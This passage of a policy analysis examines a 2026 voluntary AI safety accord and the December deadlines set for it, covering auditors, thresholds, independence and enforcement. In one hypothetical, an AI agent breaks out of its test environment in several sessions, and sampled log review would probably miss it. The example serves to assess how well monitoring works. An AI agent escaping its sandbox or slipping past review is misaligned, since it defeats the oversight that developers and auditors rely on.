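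### How the accord compares with the earlier pledges

The table applies the ten questions to the accord and to the statement that the White House issued on 3 December.

| Question | Accord, 29 September | Added on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which models | Frontier models that the company trains and deploys; "frontier" not defined | Nothing |
| 2. Which harms | "Areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; models that break into systems | Nothing |
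| 3. Which tests | None named; the companies promise monitoring | A plan for technical controls, to be announced |
| 4. How much elicitation | No answer | No answer |
| 5. What is too dangerous | No threshold | No threshold |
| 6. What follows | The company fixes "issues"; no mention of withholding a model | Nothing |
| 7. Who tests | The company; an outside auditor or evaluator checks its controls | A date for hiring the auditor |
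| 8. When | During training and deployment; no test specifically required before release | Dates for setting up the process, none for a test |
| 9. What is public | No answer | The plan for technical controls |
| 10. Who may change it | No procedure; signatories meet regularly to set standards | Coordination through the Frontier Model Forum |

The accord's largest addition to the July 2023 White House commitments is the outside check on the company itself. The accord also applies throughout training and, unlike those commitments, is not limited to models that exceed the industry frontier.

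In other respects the accord is weaker. It omits the companies' 2023 promises of red-teaming and a public report for each significant new model, and it does not mention self-replication, radiological weapons, bias or discrimination. The phrase "areas like" could cover these topics, but a company could leave them out without breaking its word. The accord also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop at a threshold, though all six signatories had joined the Seoul commitments and signing the accord did not release them from those.

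Each kind of promise is of little use without the other, since controls need a threshold to enforce and someone has to check that the company applies it. The signatories could have combined the two by adding one sentence saying that the auditor will check whether the company followed its own published safety framework. Instead, the auditor examines "controls, monitoring, and detection", which a company can define more narrowly than its framework.

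### How binding it is

Duball reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing" by the developers. The White House announced no means of enforcement. According to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, when reporters asked why the rules were not tougher, Trump answered that the chief executives "love" America.

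His more substantial reason was that the models' complexity makes it "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". This is a fair point about judging what a model might do, which even its developer finds difficult. It has less force against checking controls, because an auditor does not have to understand how a model works to find out whether the company kept logs of its actions, whether someone read them, and how long the company took to respond to an alarm.

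The accord could still have some legal effect. A company that falsely tells customers it has hired an independent auditor has made a specific factual claim, and deceptive-practices law applies to such claims. Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but five days later he named its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, one of four leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force. The others are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office.

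The force coordinates federal AI policy and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring. It can ask the companies about their progress, but a company that ignored it would break no rule in the accord.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", which creates a legal risk. Competitors who agree to hold back products can break antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A shared rule about how long to keep logs is unlikely to lead to such a suit, but a shared score above which nobody releases a model could, because it would keep products off the market. Company lawyers may therefore steer the meetings towards paperwork and away from question 5 (what result is too dangerous), unless Congress or the antitrust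 authorities give the companies some protection.

### The dates set on 3 December

The accord had no timetable when the companies signed it. Nine weeks later, task force officials and company representatives met and agreed on dates. The table follows two accounts of the White House statement, CNA (2026) and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The second is from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and quotes part of the statement at greater length.

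| Step | Date | Wording | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | The companies agreed to do it | Its size and powers |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies agreed to do it | The auditor's access, and when it must report |
| Announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | The companies agreed to do it | When the controls must work |
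| Have "minimum internal standards" for controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" to it | Whether all six share one minimum |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" do it | What the committee will have to review |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does, because outsiders can now tell whether a company has missed a deadline, which they could not do under the September text. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and any company without one will have missed its deadline.

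The deadlines are for setting up a process, and none requires a finished audit. A company could comply with the third step by announcing on 31 December that its controls will be ready in 2029. The deadlines also leave open when an auditor must start work, whether anyone outside the company will see the auditor's report, and what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

The wording is weakest for the board committee. A company that "will aim to" hold a first meeting can later say that it tried and could not find a date. The caution is understandable because directors are busy and some boards may have to appoint new members. But a first meeting is the easiest of the five steps to arrange, and the committee is the only body in the accord that could overrule management.

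The dates are also in an odd order, since the companies hire an auditor by the end of December but need not have any standards for it to apply until a month later. An auditor hired on the last permitted day will have had 31 days when the committee meets in January, and the company may still have been writing its standards during that time. The committee would then be reviewing compliance based on what management told it.

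The White House statement also describes the auditor's task differently. In September, the outside firm was to assess whether controls work as intended. Under the December wording, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean monitoring the model itself and would be a much larger job. The wording may be only a loose summary, because the statement does not mention testing a model or giving the auditor access to one. A company that preferred the smaller job could point to the text it signed.

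TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the statement, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safety controls. In 2025, the forum's members included Amazon and Microsoft but not Nvidia or xAI. Unless the membership has changed, Amazon and Microsoft could help write the standards for an accord they did not sign, while Nvidia and xAI, which signed it, would have no vote. Amazon could also adopt the standards without signing anything, which would be a practical way to act on its remark about working collectively.

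### What an auditor could check without a standard

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. An auditor who started work in January could therefore compare a company's conduct only with the company's own documents.

An auditor can still do useful work. Suppose Larkfield's rules require it to review a random 10% of its agents' sessions and to investigate every alarm within 24 hours. An auditor can count the reviewed sessions, compare the times of alarms and investigations, and interview the staff. If Larkfield reviewed only 4% of sessions, or took a week to investigate alarms, the auditor will find out. Few outsiders have been able to check such things before.

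Suppose Larkfield follows its rules perfectly, and an agent breaks out of its test environment in five separate sessions. If each session has a 10% chance of review, the chance that nobody reviews any of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The controls are "operating as intended", yet they are more likely to miss this agent than catch it. To object, the auditor would need a standard requiring a review rate above 10%, and neither the accord nor Larkfield's rules sets one.

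Sampling limits what an auditor can conclude even about whether the company follows its own rules. If the auditor finds that Larkfield properly handled all 60 closed alarms in a random sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% for the share of closed alarms handled badly. That may be good enough, but the sample includes only alarms that went off, so it provides no information about escapes the system missed. To learn about those, the auditor would have to stage some, which requires access to Larkfield's systems and its permission to attack them.

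Audits of very different depth can therefore end with the same sentence. In the January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. The levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, range from audits of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Because the levels grade the audit, a high level gives more reason to believe the auditor's findings but does not mean that the model is safe.

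An auditor that spent two weeks at Larkfield reading documents would be near the bottom of that scale, or below it. One that had permanent access to the logs, could question engineers without a manager present and could stage escapes without warning would be much nearer the top. The accord allows either. If each signatory had to announce the level of its audit as well as the auditor's name, readers could compare the six companies and see which had chosen the least rigorous audits.

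Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing to include two tasks: verifying a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep access to non-public information. The accord provides for something like the first task, but nobody can do much of the second until the companies, the Frontier Model Forum or a government writes the standards.

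### Whether the auditors will be independent

The accord requires an "independent" auditor and an "independent" board committee but does not define "independent" for either. The company chooses the auditor, presumably pays it, and decides what the auditor may see. Financial auditors are in a similar position, but rules limit what else they may sell to a client, and regulators can punish them. According to Crowell & Moring, California is setting up a process for validating AI auditors, but the signatories have not promised to use a firm that passes it.

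Having so few clients makes the pressure worse. If one firm audited all six companies for equal fees, it would lose a sixth of that income if one took offense and left. A firm with hundreds of clients can more easily afford to lose one. Audit firms also benefit from the accord because it creates demand for their services, so their praise for it should carry somewhat less weight.

The December timetable creates another conflict of interest. A company that hires its auditor before writing its standards will be tempted to ask the auditor to help write them. The advice might be excellent, since experienced auditors know which rules can be checked, but the same firm would later have to judge whether standards it had helped write were working. Hiring one firm to advise and another to audit would avoid this, but each company would then need two qualified firms, when there may be barely enough for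 each to hire one.

Restricted access can damage an audit as much as bias can. METR relied mainly on Amazon's own results for Nova 2.0 Lite, and an auditor under the accord might similarly see only the logs that a company selected. The auditor could warn readers by publishing a list of what it requested and did not get, but only if the company allowed it. The accord contains no promise to let auditors report without interference, and the frameworks that SaferAI graded contained none either.

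A hired auditor can still be of some use, because even a firm that wants to keep its client has a reputation to protect and will hesitate to certify monitoring that does not exist.

### "This is a start"

The signatories anticipated the complaint that the accord requires too little. Zuckerberg told reporters that nobody saw it as "the only thing that we will ever do" and called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". In a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), he called it a "significant positive step" by "every major American lab", a description that leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. Amodei said that AI has "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion.

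This defence has some merit. An agreement with numerical thresholds would have taken much longer to negotiate, and the companies that had most recently resisted outside control might not have signed. Meta, Nvidia and xAI have accepted the principle that someone outside the company should check its controls. The dates of 3 December also show that the process did not end with the text.

Defenders of the 2023 commitments made the same argument, and the test then was whether further steps would follow. Some did, including the Seoul thresholds and California's law, but Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A first step towards stricter rules looks much like a substitute for them, and the accord leaves both possibilities open by stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

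Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center is sceptical. He told NPR, in remarks that Duball quotes, that the risks will fall only through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. That goes too far, since an auditor who found a broken alarm would reduce the risk a little without any law. But Pascal is right that the accord barely changes the incentives. A company that delays a model to repair its controls bears the whole cost of the delay, and a rival faces no penalty for skipping such repairs.

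Congress could change that. Crowell & Moring says that the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that OpenAI supports, includes many of the accord's principles. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that Congress would eventually have to legislate on AI safety. But Johnson told reporters that technical progress and an "elusive" consensus had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete.

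The companies can show how good a start this is before any law passes. By the end of January, each could publish its auditor's name and terms of engagement, the minimum standards it has adopted, and a deadline for its first audit report. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due around 1 February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced the force and one day after the last of the December deadlines, so its four leaders will be able to report which companies met those deadlines.
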